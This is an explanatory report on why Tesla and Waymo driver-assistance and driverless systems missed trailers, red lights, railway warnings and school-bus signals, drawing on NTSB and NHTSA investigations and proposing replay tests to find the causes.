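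The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the main source on the crash, reports that the weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car. A witness driving behind the truck told investigators that glare was not a problem. The sun therefore probably didn't dazzle the camera, but the trailer may still have had low contrast with the sky. The sun probably lit the side of the trailer that faced the car, and a sunlit white surface can be nearly as bright as the sky behind it. Nobody can measure the contrast, because the images investigators recovered from the car came from an earlier, unrelated event.

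The car's design is enough to explain the failure, even without the bright sky. Its collision warning and emergency braking used a camera and a radar to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. The car logged no detections of any kind. The NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one.

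Other manufacturers' systems had the same limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, contacted a dozen manufacturers after the crash. None reported that its emergency braking was designed for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) records that the agency closed its inquiry in January 2017 after finding no defect, since the systems had performed as designed.

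### A trailer before dawn at Delray Beach

A similar crash happened in very different light at Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. It was 6:17 a.m., four minutes before civil twilight, and that stretch of highway had no street lighting. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020), a truck leaving a farm slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and pulled out across the road. A Model 3 on Autopilot hit the trailer at 69 mph without braking and passed underneath, killing the car's driver.

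A bright sky cannot explain this crash, although darkness can also reduce contrast. The trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge, and the truck is visible in the car's forward camera video. Tesla told the NTSB that its vision software "did not consistently detect and track" the truck, which suggests it detected the truck some of the time. The car would make an emergency stop only if the camera's detections matched an object in the radar data, and they never did. Tesla also said that unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification, and that the braking system was not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

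The radar may have failed to confirm the truck because the truck was crossing the car's path at right angles. Radar measures how fast an object is moving towards or away from the car, so a crossing truck gives a speed reading similar to that of a bridge or an overhead sign. Radar software often ignores such readings to prevent needless braking. The NTSB does not establish whether that happened here.

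A late detection would have left very little time to brake. The truck was moving at about 11 mph, and the car hit it roughly 42 feet behind the truck's front bumper, so the truck had been crossing the car's path for about 2.6 seconds. The car covered about 80 metres in that time, and stopping from 69 mph at 8 m/s² takes 59 metres. To stop before the truck, the car would have had to start braking within about 0.7 seconds of the truck entering its path. To have more time, the software would have had to predict the crossing before the truck entered the lane.

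### What the drivers did

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. At Williston, the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the system detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB could not determine why he was inattentive.

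The driver at Delray Beach had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first warning would have come after about 25 seconds. His wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot, so a short lapse in attention may have been enough for him to crash.

The NTSB also listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in both crashes, because it let drivers disengage from driving. Tesla wrote in its manual that automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, but the software worked on any road with adequate lane markings. The highway at Delray Beach had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. For that crash, the NTSB also cited Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such restrictions. Tesla held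 that such formal limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

### Three reasons to miss a trailer

A detector can miss a trailer because the image has too little contrast. A simple measure of contrast is

C = |L_object − L_background| / L_background,

where L is brightness. If the sky has a brightness of 100 and the trailer 95, the contrast is 5 percent. The trailer's edges may then be hard to distinguish from noise in the image, whatever the detector has learned.

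A detector can also miss a visible trailer because its training labels did not include that kind of object or that view of it. The back of a truck has lights, a number plate and wheels close together, while the side is a long, high box with a gap underneath. If labellers marked only the backs of vehicles, the detector would learn to reject any sides in the training images as background.

If a detector depends on background, it can recognise the side of a trailer but has learned to associate it with other settings, such as depots. A road running towards the horizon then lowers the detector's confidence that a trailer is present. The experiments with swapped backgrounds show that detectors can behave this way.

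A counterfactual replay could separate these causes. The table shows what should happen if only one of them is at work.

| Change to the recorded scene | Low contrast | View missing from the labels | Background dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the trailer dark red | Detected | Missed | Missed |
| Show the trailer's back, equally faint | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Move the side view to a depot, equally faint | Missed | Missed | Detected |

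In a real collision, the vision system may miss a trailer for more than one reason. It might detect a faint trailer in a depot but not on a highway, in which case changing either the contrast or the setting would be enough for the system to detect it.

The findings about both Florida crashes best fit the explanation that crossing vehicles were missing from the training data, but "not designed to" could also mean that engineers wrote rules that ignored these vehicles after detection. The NTSB reports do not describe the training data, so they don't show which explanation is right.

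### Obstacles without a label

Adding labels for the sides of trailers would not help software detect a fallen ladder or a loose sofa. To detect unlabelled obstacles, software can estimate which parts of the space ahead are occupied without naming what occupies them, or mark regions that resemble none of the classes it was trained on. Engineers can also use a detector that takes written prompts, such as Grounding DINO.

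Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that unfamiliar objects are no longer always the main difficulty. In the street-scene test of Grounding DINO, an added object's location mattered more than its type. This is encouraging for detecting new kinds of objects, but less so for detecting objects in unusual positions.

The 2026 experiments by Cercola and colleagues resemble the Williston crash more closely. The Alpamayo-1.5 driving model hardly changed its plan when a vehicle was turned sideways across its lane, even though it generated text explaining that the car should stop. Neither study tested Tesla's software, and both used generated or simulated obstacles, so they do not show how often a Tesla would now miss a real trailer.

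Braking for every unidentified object would cause false alarms, because steam, shadows and plastic bags can look like obstacles. The Model S at Williston required its radar to confirm an unclassified object before emergency braking. Such a rule prevents false alarms, but it also means that a failure of either the camera or the radar can prevent emergency braking.

### The investigation of Full Self-Driving

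Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more capable driver-assistance product. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and this stage typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

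NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage of its investigation, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency was examining six more crashes as possibly related. NHTSA also found additional crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

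The suspected defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras no longer have a usable view. This software is necessary because an object detector outputs no box both for an empty road and for a road where fog hides a stopped car. According to NHTSA (2026), the new stage focuses on whether FSD can detect the degraded view and alert the driver in time to respond. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact.

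Tesla began work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks, among other things, why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks Tesla to justify public statements, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes such claims has less reason to take over when fog appears.

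The deadline for a reply was 12 August. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article dated 5 December from the Chinese outlet 试驾备忘录 (2026), still presents the dispute over sensors as open and mentions no finding or recall.

### How fog and glare hide a vehicle

Fog scatters light, so the contrast of an object falls with distance. A standard approximation is

C(d) = C₀ × e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast at close range, d is the distance and β measures the density of the fog. Take fog with a β of 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 130 metres, and a dark vehicle with a C₀ of 1. Its contrast is 47 percent at 25 metres, 22 percent at 50 metres and 5 percent at 100 metres.

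A detector that needs a contrast of 20 percent would first find the vehicle at 54 metres. A car travelling at 65 mph needs 60 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so if the vehicle ahead is stationary, the car would hit it at about 22 mph even if the brakes responded instantly. A driver who takes two seconds to respond to an alert would travel 58 metres before braking. The car therefore has to alert the driver as soon as it meets fog, and it may also have to slow down before it detects anything.

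Glare reduces contrast by adding stray light to all or part of the image. If the stray light is nine times as bright as the background, contrast falls to a tenth of its original value. When the light exceeds what the sensor can record, the affected pixels carry no information about the vehicle. Tesla announced in April 2025 that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation from glare. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the method or which vehicles had it.

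### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla argues that adding a sensor can make a system less reliable. According to 试驾备忘录's summary of Musk's reasoning, conflicting data from several sensors create ambiguity, which is more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla tried its own high-precision radar in some Model S and Model X cars, but dropped it on the grounds that it lowered the effective signal-to-noise ratio. The company relies instead on training its vision models on very large amounts of driving data.

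Critics reply that more training cannot recover information that never reached the camera. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying Electrek, reports that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. Musk later conceded in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available. Such radars are now common, which weakens his objection. Many Chinese manufacturers also fit lidar as a backup. Because lidar uses light, fog and dust affect it too, but radar's radio waves pass through them much more easily.

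Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. In an invented example, a camera and a radar each detect 90 percent of obstacles in clear air and give a false alarm on 1 percent of empty stretches of road. In fog, the camera's detection rate falls to 30 percent. The figures in the table hold if the two sensors' errors are independent.

| Car brakes if | Obstacles missed, clear air | False alarms, clear air | Obstacles missed, fog |
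|---|---|---|---|
| The camera detects something | 10% | 1% | 70% |
| Both sensors detect something | 19% | 0.01% | 73% |
| Either sensor detects something | 1% | about 2% | 7% |

Musk has a point about conflicting sensors, since braking whenever either one registers an obstacle nearly doubles the false alarms. But the example also shows what a car without radar loses in fog. Both Florida cars had radar, but at Delray Beach the system required the two sensors to agree, so the radar could not make up for the camera's unsteady detection. Those crashes are therefore weak evidence for or against a modern radar with a different rule.

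Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has now requested the related tests and internal messages. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers found, or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

### Applying the four questions

| Question | Williston | Delray Beach | FSD in poor visibility |
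|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system sense and recognise the object? | No record of it | Not consistently | In the additional crashes, it lost or never detected the vehicle ahead |
| Was the image adequate? | Unknown | Dark, but the truck is visible in the video | Probably not |
| Were the surroundings unusual? | A trailer across a highway | A trailer across a highway | Unusual visibility, but a vehicle ahead is ordinary |
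| Would ordinary surroundings have changed the result? | No published replay | No published replay | No published replay |

Background dependence is most plausible in the Delray Beach crash, because the truck was visible in the image but the software detected it only intermittently. But an unfamiliar side view would also cause intermittent detection, and the braking system was not designed for crossing traffic. Crossing trucks were common at that spot, where about 100 large vehicles entered or left the farm each day, though that does not mean they were common in Tesla's training data.

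Spurious correlations are an unlikely explanation for the crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead. Another vehicle in the same lane is typical of a road scene, so relying on context should have made it easier to detect. Degraded images are enough to explain the misses. Both causes could still contribute, because fog also changes the look of the whole scene. A detector trained on few foggy roads might miss a nearby vehicle that was still clear enough to recognise.

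Engineers could test this by editing the recorded frames in two ways. One edit would restore the vehicle's contrast and leave the rest of the scene foggy. The other would clear the scene but leave the vehicle, and a narrow band around it, as faint as before. Only the first edit should restore the detection if the degraded image of the vehicle caused the miss, and only the second if the foggy surroundings caused it. People could also look for the vehicle in the original frames, though they would need the full sensor data rather than a compressed video.

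Outsiders cannot run these tests, and the federal crash records available to them are redacted, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) note in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the necessary material, including crash videos, the type of road at each site, and the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Investigators could use this material to check whether FSD missed vehicles at distances where it normally detects them in similar fog, and whether those misses were more common on unusual roads. NHTSA also requested counts of training images with fog, glare and dust, but only for the software that detects a degraded view. Investigators would need the same counts for the object detector's training data to find out whether the detector had learned to associate vehicles only with clear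 surroundings.

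## Tesla cars that ran red lights

NHTSA is investigating reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving (FSD) drove through red lights, which are bright and usually hang where a camera can easily see them. Some of the cars had stopped completely first, so they had probably responded to the light. This makes a simple failure to see the light less likely, but the public evidence does not show why the cars started again.

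### What the reports describe

NHTSA opened the investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles and 58 reports of traffic violations. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

| Alleged violation | Owner complaints | Media reports | Manufacturer's crash reports |
|---|---|---|---|
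| Running a red light, or not staying stopped at one | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| Entering oncoming lanes, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 1 | 4 |

The figures add up to 58, but NHTSA warns against adding them because some complaints allege more than one violation. The last column adds up to 12, although the document lists only 11 crash reports, so at least one crash probably appears in two rows.

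The six crash reports are the strongest evidence about red lights. In each, a Tesla with FSD on ran a red light and then collided with another vehicle, and four of the crashes caused injuries. The 18 complaints and the media report are less certain. They describe cars that did not stay stopped, did not stop fully, or did not detect or display the light's colour correctly. Only the detection and display problems are directly about recognition, and NHTSA does not give a separate count for each problem.

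The cases of driving into oncoming lanes involve road markings and wrong-way signs, so they provide little evidence about traffic lights. The turn-lane cases may be more relevant, because a system that misidentifies its lane could also follow the light for the wrong lane.

By 3 December, the total had risen to 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, counts 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. The increase is 38 percent, though Electrek (2026) gives it as 60 percent. The letter does not divide the 80 by type, so the number of red-light cases is unknown. News of the investigation may have prompted some of the 18 new complaints. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven each month with FSD on, so that it could turn such counts into a rate.

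Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but it got several extensions. According to NHTSA (2026), Tesla said in January that a keyword search had left 8,313 records for its staff to check by hand. On 2 September, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the case as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, with no recall. No public sign of an upgrade or closure had appeared by early December. The investigation is separate from the one into reduced visibility.

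### Stopping and then going

NHTSA writes that in at least some of the incidents, the car appeared to stop completely before entering the junction. According to Sina, investigators took this to mean that the cameras may have recognised the light and the system then made a bad decision. NHTSA does not draw that conclusion in its opening document.

A complete stop is good evidence that the system had a reason to stop, but the reason may not have been the light. The car may have stopped behind another car, or because its map showed a light at that junction. The system may also have recognised the red light and then stopped detecting it. A light 4 metres above the camera is about 6 degrees above the horizontal from 40 metres away, but 18 degrees from 12 metres away, so it may be near the edge of the image or outside it when the car reaches the line.

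Background dependence alone does not explain this sequence well. The scene behind the light hardly changes while the car is stopped, so a background that made the detector miss the light should have done so throughout the wait. Something else probably changed, such as a neighbouring light or the traffic. The background could still have contributed by keeping the detector's score so close to its threshold that a small change in the image would make it miss the light.

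Owners' complaints describe at least two patterns. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11656974* (2025), a complaint on NHTSA's list for this investigation, a Model Y owner wrote that the car continued towards red lights at about 70 mph without slowing. A missed light would explain that better than a bad decision after a stop. In vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11715178* (2026), a Model 3 owner wrote that the car had twice run a red light: "It slows almost to a stop then takes off." Nobody has verified either account, but they suggest that the red-light cases may not all have the same cause.

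NHTSA's main concern is whether the driver has a fair chance to intervene. If a stopped car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes after 1.5 seconds, it will stop about 3 metres past where it started, which may be short of the crossing traffic. But a driver who has just seen the car stop for the light has little reason to expect it to start again. At 70 mph, a driver with the same reaction time needs about 117 metres to stop, and has to decide from that far away that the car won't brake.

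### Five possible explanations

| Explanation | What the log should show | When the failure should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses the light or misreads its colour | No light, or the wrong colour | More often when the light is small, faint or in glare |
| The system follows another lane's light | Both colours correct, but the wrong light matched to the car's lane | When the other light turns green |
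| The system treats moving traffic as a cue to go | The car's own light recognised as red | Just after nearby cars move, and rarely on an empty road |
| The map is wrong | A conflict between the map and the camera, or a light that the map assigns to the wrong lane | On most passes through the same junction, until the map changes |
| The planner makes a bad choice | The car's own light recognised as red | In particular arrangements of lanes and traffic |

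A driving model trained on human driving could easily learn to start moving when other cars do, because when the car in the next lane starts, the light has usually just turned green for both lanes. The model could then run a red light when only the next lane has a green arrow. This would be a spurious correlation like those in models that learn the wrong cue for braking, but the cue would be the movement of traffic rather than the scenery.

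When a Tesla starts through a red light, it is hard to tell whether it is responding to another lane's light or to moving traffic, because a green arrow usually sets the neighbouring cars in motion. The cause is clearer when only one of the two changes. If the Tesla starts when the arrow turns green and no other car is waiting, it is probably following the wrong light. If it starts when a neighbouring car creeps forward while every light is red, it is probably following the traffic.

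A junction's layout can also make it easier for a system to pick the wrong light. *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems* reproduces a December 2025 complaint in which an owner wrote that a Model Y had stopped at a red light that "sits back" and had run two red lights. When two sets of lights are close together, a system might follow the farther one, though the complaint alone can't establish that this happened.

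The car's display may not show whether the system recognised the light, because in an end-to-end driving model, the part that draws a red light on the screen need not control the car. In experiments by Cercola and colleagues, the Alpamayo-1.5 model registered obstacles in its internal features but still planned to drive into them. NHTSA asked Tesla about conflicts between what the system displays and what it plans to do.

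### The junction in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. After working with the state's police and transportation authority, NHTSA wrote that the problem "may be repeatable". Sina reports that the inquiry confirmed the problem was repeatable, which goes further than NHTSA's wording.

The repetition is unlikely to be a coincidence. The United States has roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic lights. If the 25 reports about red lights were spread over them at random, the chance that any two would involve the same junction would be about 0.1 percent. The true chance is higher because far more Teslas pass through some junctions than others. NHTSA does not say how many incidents or drivers were involved, and one person who used the junction every day could have reported several incidents.

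Repeated failures at one junction suggest that something about the place contributed, but many things there stay the same from one visit to the next, including the view behind the lights, their position, a separate turn arrow, the lane layout and the map entry. Reliance on the background could explain the repeated failures at Joppa, but so could a map fault or confusion with another lane's light.

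Comparing the cars' behaviour at Joppa at different times of day could help narrow down the cause. The view behind a traffic light looks very different at night, but the map and the lanes stay the same. Failures at all hours would suggest that the map or the lane layout was the cause, while failures only in certain lighting would suggest that it was the appearance of the scene. Investigators could also test the same software at junctions with a similar layout but different scenery. If the cars failed there too, the scenery at Joppa would be a less likely cause.

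NHTSA says Tesla has since acted to address the problem at this junction, but doesn't say how. Tesla is more likely to have edited the map or written a rule than to have retrained the model, because retraining can change the model's behaviour everywhere. Even if a map edit worked, it would not prove that the map had been wrong, because correct map data can also compensate for a camera that misses the light.

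The correction also makes the original failure harder to study, because a car with current software may behave properly at Joppa. Investigators would need the software and map versions from the time of each incident, and NHTSA asked Tesla to identify both for every report.

### The moon and other false alarms

Teslas have also made the opposite error, mistaking other things for working traffic lights and real stop signs. In July 2021, an owner posted a video in which the car's display showed a low, yellow moon as an amber traffic light, and the car kept trying to slow down. In another video from that year, a Tesla followed a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, and its display showed a stream of lights along the road. Drivers have also reported cars reacting to pictures of stop signs on billboards. These accounts illustrate what can go wrong when a system relies too little on context, but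 they do not show how common such errors are.

The moon can look much like an amber light to a detector that considers only colour, shape and size. It is about half a degree wide, the same as a standard 30-centimetre traffic light lens at 34 metres. A detector could tell them apart by their surroundings, since the moon has no pole or housing, and by how the image changes over time. If a car drives 17 metres towards a light 34 metres away, the light appears to double in width, while the moon stays the same size.

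The lights on the truck were real traffic lights, so recognising their appearance more accurately would not have helped. The system needed to take into account that they were unlit and moving with the truck.

In the earlier worked example, the background penalty that makes the detector miss real signs away from junctions also prevents false alarms. A clear picture of a stop sign on a roadside billboard scores 3 − 1 = 2, below the threshold of 2.5, so the detector doesn't report it. Without the penalty, the picture would score 3 and the detector would report a stop sign.

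Autoware makes a similar trade-off by relying on mapped traffic lights, which would usually stop it from mistaking the moon for a traffic light but also from recognizing temporary lights at roadworks.

False alarms may depend on local conditions too. In another complaint in *2026 TESLA MODEL Y Forward Collision Avoidance Problems*, an owner reported that a Model Y repeatedly braked for no reason on cruise control and Autopilot, and that the owner could reproduce the problem on the same parts of a highway.

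Engineers can reduce the conflict by choosing context that helps decide whether a light or sign applies to the car. The moon stays the same size as the car moves, which is strong evidence anywhere in the world that it is not a traffic light. The absence of a junction is weaker evidence, because traffic lights are also found at roadworks and pedestrian crossings.

### Railway crossings

A group of US senators urged NHTSA in September 2025 to investigate FSD at railway crossings because of a growing number of near-collisions, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA included crossings in PE25012 and named them in its December letter. Sina also reports that a car using FSD drove onto railway tracks in Pennsylvania in June 2025. A freight train hit the car several minutes after the people inside had got out.

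*Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes a dashcam video that the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted in August 2026. The Tesla approached a railway crossing at 9 mph with FSD on, while the warning lights flashed and a train sounded its horn. The car slowed but then tried to cross, and Xing braked. He was using FSD version 14.3.7, the newest release at the time. Lambert counts at least three such cases that Electrek documented that year.

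The warning lights are visible in the video, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation. The car also slowed, which suggests that the system had responded to something, perhaps the crossing itself. It may not have recognised the warning lights. Unlike ordinary traffic lights, American crossings usually have two red lights side by side that flash alternately, and software designed for a steady red light could misinterpret them.

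Training examples could also teach a model to slow down at a railroad crossing and then continue. Suppose that 20 trains a day each close a crossing for two minutes. The crossing is then closed for 40 minutes a day, or less than 3 percent of the time. If cars arrive at random, slowing down and driving on is right more than 97 percent of the time. A model that followed this rule could do well on average even if it gave too little weight to the warning lights.

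Engineers could test whether the flashing lights at a railway crossing affect the car's plan by using two versions of the same recording, one with the lights flashing and one with them dark, with no train visible in either. If the planned speed is the same in both, the lights are not influencing it. If the model stops for the lights at a road junction but not at a crossing, the setting probably affects its response. Lambert describes no such test, and the videos alone don't establish why the failure happens.

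### What the public record leaves out

NHTSA's crash reports come mainly from its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. According to the legal news site Mondaq, manufacturers must report certain crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. A car at 45 mph travels about 600 metres in 30 seconds, so a report does not prove that the software was in control at the moment of the crash or that it was at fault.

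The order does not require a report when a car runs a red light without crashing, so it would not have covered Xing's near miss. NHTSA learns of such cases mostly through complaints and the media. It also warns that its totals can count a crash more than once, because several sources may report it.

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that the written account can be valuable to safety researchers. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla withholds the account in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota almost never withhold theirs. Tesla argues that publication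 would harm it financially.

A typical entry contains little that could explain a failure. One *NHTSA SGO crash report*, on a Model Y in Las Vegas in April 2025, lists a speed of 69 mph, a highway, clear weather and a collision with a passenger car. Tesla withheld the account of what happened.

Electrek tries to match these entries to news reports by place, time, vehicle and outcome. Of the nine fatal crashes it had matched by 15 October 2026, one involved a stop sign. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Model 3 failed to stop at the sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025, hit a Honda Civic and killed its driver, Stephen Field, 82. Tesla confirmed in its report that driver assistance was on.

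Electrek interprets the 4 mph speed in Tesla's report as a rolling stop by FSD. If so, the system may have recognised the sign but failed to stop fully, which would be a fault in planning rather than recognition. But the driver could have slowed the car, and the record does not show whether it was using FSD or Autopilot. The speed is also hard to reconcile with a death and four injured people in the Tesla, unless the Civic was moving fast or the figure is wrong. The case can't be counted as a missed stop sign without more data.

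In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had released the written accounts of all 17 crashes it had reported for its automated cars. Electrek concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them. Tesla could publish similar accounts for owners' cars, which would help establish what happened, but short descriptions seldom show what a detector recognised or how a planner used it.

In its December letter, NHTSA asks for much of that missing detail. For every crash, Tesla has to provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show which lights, signs and markings the system recognised, whether it recognised them correctly, and whether they conflicted with the map. It must also show the system's planned movements, each stop and start, the alerts, and what the driver did. These details could distinguish between most of the explanations for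 the red-light crashes, but NHTSA does not ask for timelines of near misses.

Tesla's answers may not cover everything NHTSA asked. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records an agreement that Tesla would limit its answers about tests and software changes to the current product, FSD (Supervised), and exclude the earlier beta. A later NHTSA memo gave Tesla until 17 April to finish the crash timelines in stages. For crashes without the agreed data, Tesla could send a written account instead. Much of this material may also remain confidential.

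### Replaying a red light

A log can show that the system stopped detecting a red light, but not whether the background was the cause. A counterfactual replay could show this. Cases in which the car first stopped are especially suitable, because a stationary car's view does not depend on its software's decisions until it moves. In most replays, the recorded images stop being valid once the software steers or brakes differently from the original car.

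Engineers would replay the recording through the original software, with the original map, up to just before the car started moving. They would have to stop there because later frames show the car already moving, which could itself prompt the model to continue. They would also repeat the replay from slightly different starting points to check whether the failure recurred.

Suppose the software decides to go in 18 of 20 unaltered replays. With an ordinary junction pasted behind the same red light, it decides to go in only 1 of 20, but with a different unusual background pasted there, it does so in 17 of 20. Both backgrounds were pasted in, so the editing itself can't explain the difference between those two results. The original background therefore very probably contributed to the error.

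If changing the background made no difference, engineers could test the other explanations one at a time. They could turn the neighbouring light red, remove the moving cars, correct the map, or make the car's own light larger and brighter. They might also have to change two things at once, since a green arrow and moving traffic could each make the car start on its own.

Outsiders could not run this test without Tesla's recordings, its maps and the software version from the day of the incident. NHTSA has asked Tesla for every test and simulation related to the suspected defect, which should include any such replay Tesla has already run.

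## Waymo cars, school buses, a utility pole and closed roads

Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses that were picking up or dropping off children, but then drove past them too soon, much as some Teslas stopped at red lights and then ran them. More is publicly known about the cause in Waymo's case, because the company described the fault in a recall report. Waymo also filed reports about a car that hit a utility pole and about cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. In most of the bus cases and in the pole case, the software detected the object and the error came afterwards, but Waymo acknowledges that some of the cars that entered closed lanes did not recognise the signs.

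### Making way for a stopped bus

An American school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. In Texas, approaching drivers have to stop and stay stopped. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia passed a bus with its arm extended. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote for NHTSA, the affected cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. Waymo's software had features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

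These features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. Waymo traces the problem to a release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and included a new method of predicting what other road users will do. Because of the new predictions, the software treated the car as being in the way when the car should have waited. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. An update to one component had made an older one work incorrectly, and engineers could easily miss this if they tested only whether the new predictions were more accurate on average.

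Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo sent out a correction so that its cars prioritize staying still for a bus with active signals over making way. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault, issued between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated when it opened the investigation that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so this was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The true rate of violations was probably higher, because a car gets a citation only if somebody records and reports the violation.

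The Austin school district had documented 19 cases by December. In one, a car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road", according to the district's letter in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The district asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined and maintained that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports.

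### A wrong answer from Michigan

The problem continued after the correction. The NTSB is investigating a case from the morning of 12 January 2026 (file number HWY26FH007) and has published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In daylight and clear weather, a school bus had stopped in Austin on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

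The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software but does not steer the car. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

This looks like a different fault from the one in the recall, where the software calculated that the car was blocking a priority vehicle. In this case the software seems to have had low confidence in its reading of the signals, and the human assistant gave it the wrong answer. Changing the order of priorities would not have prevented that. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and it has not said what the assistant could see, how long the assistant had to reply, or how confident the software was before it sent the question.

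On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA also intends to determine what caused the incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If many turn out to resemble the January case, the original correction may have worked as designed but not addressed other causes.

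St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, although schools are closed for much of the summer and not every violation leads to a citation.

Background dependence probably does not explain the cases in the recall. The cars had slowed or stopped, so the software had responded to the bus. Waymo attributes the error to how the software predicted other vehicles' movements and what it then chose to do. The recall report does not describe the images or the streets. The setting may still have mattered, but through the positions of the vehicles rather than the scenery. Replaying the cases with a different street pasted behind the bus would not change those positions, so the error would probably remain.

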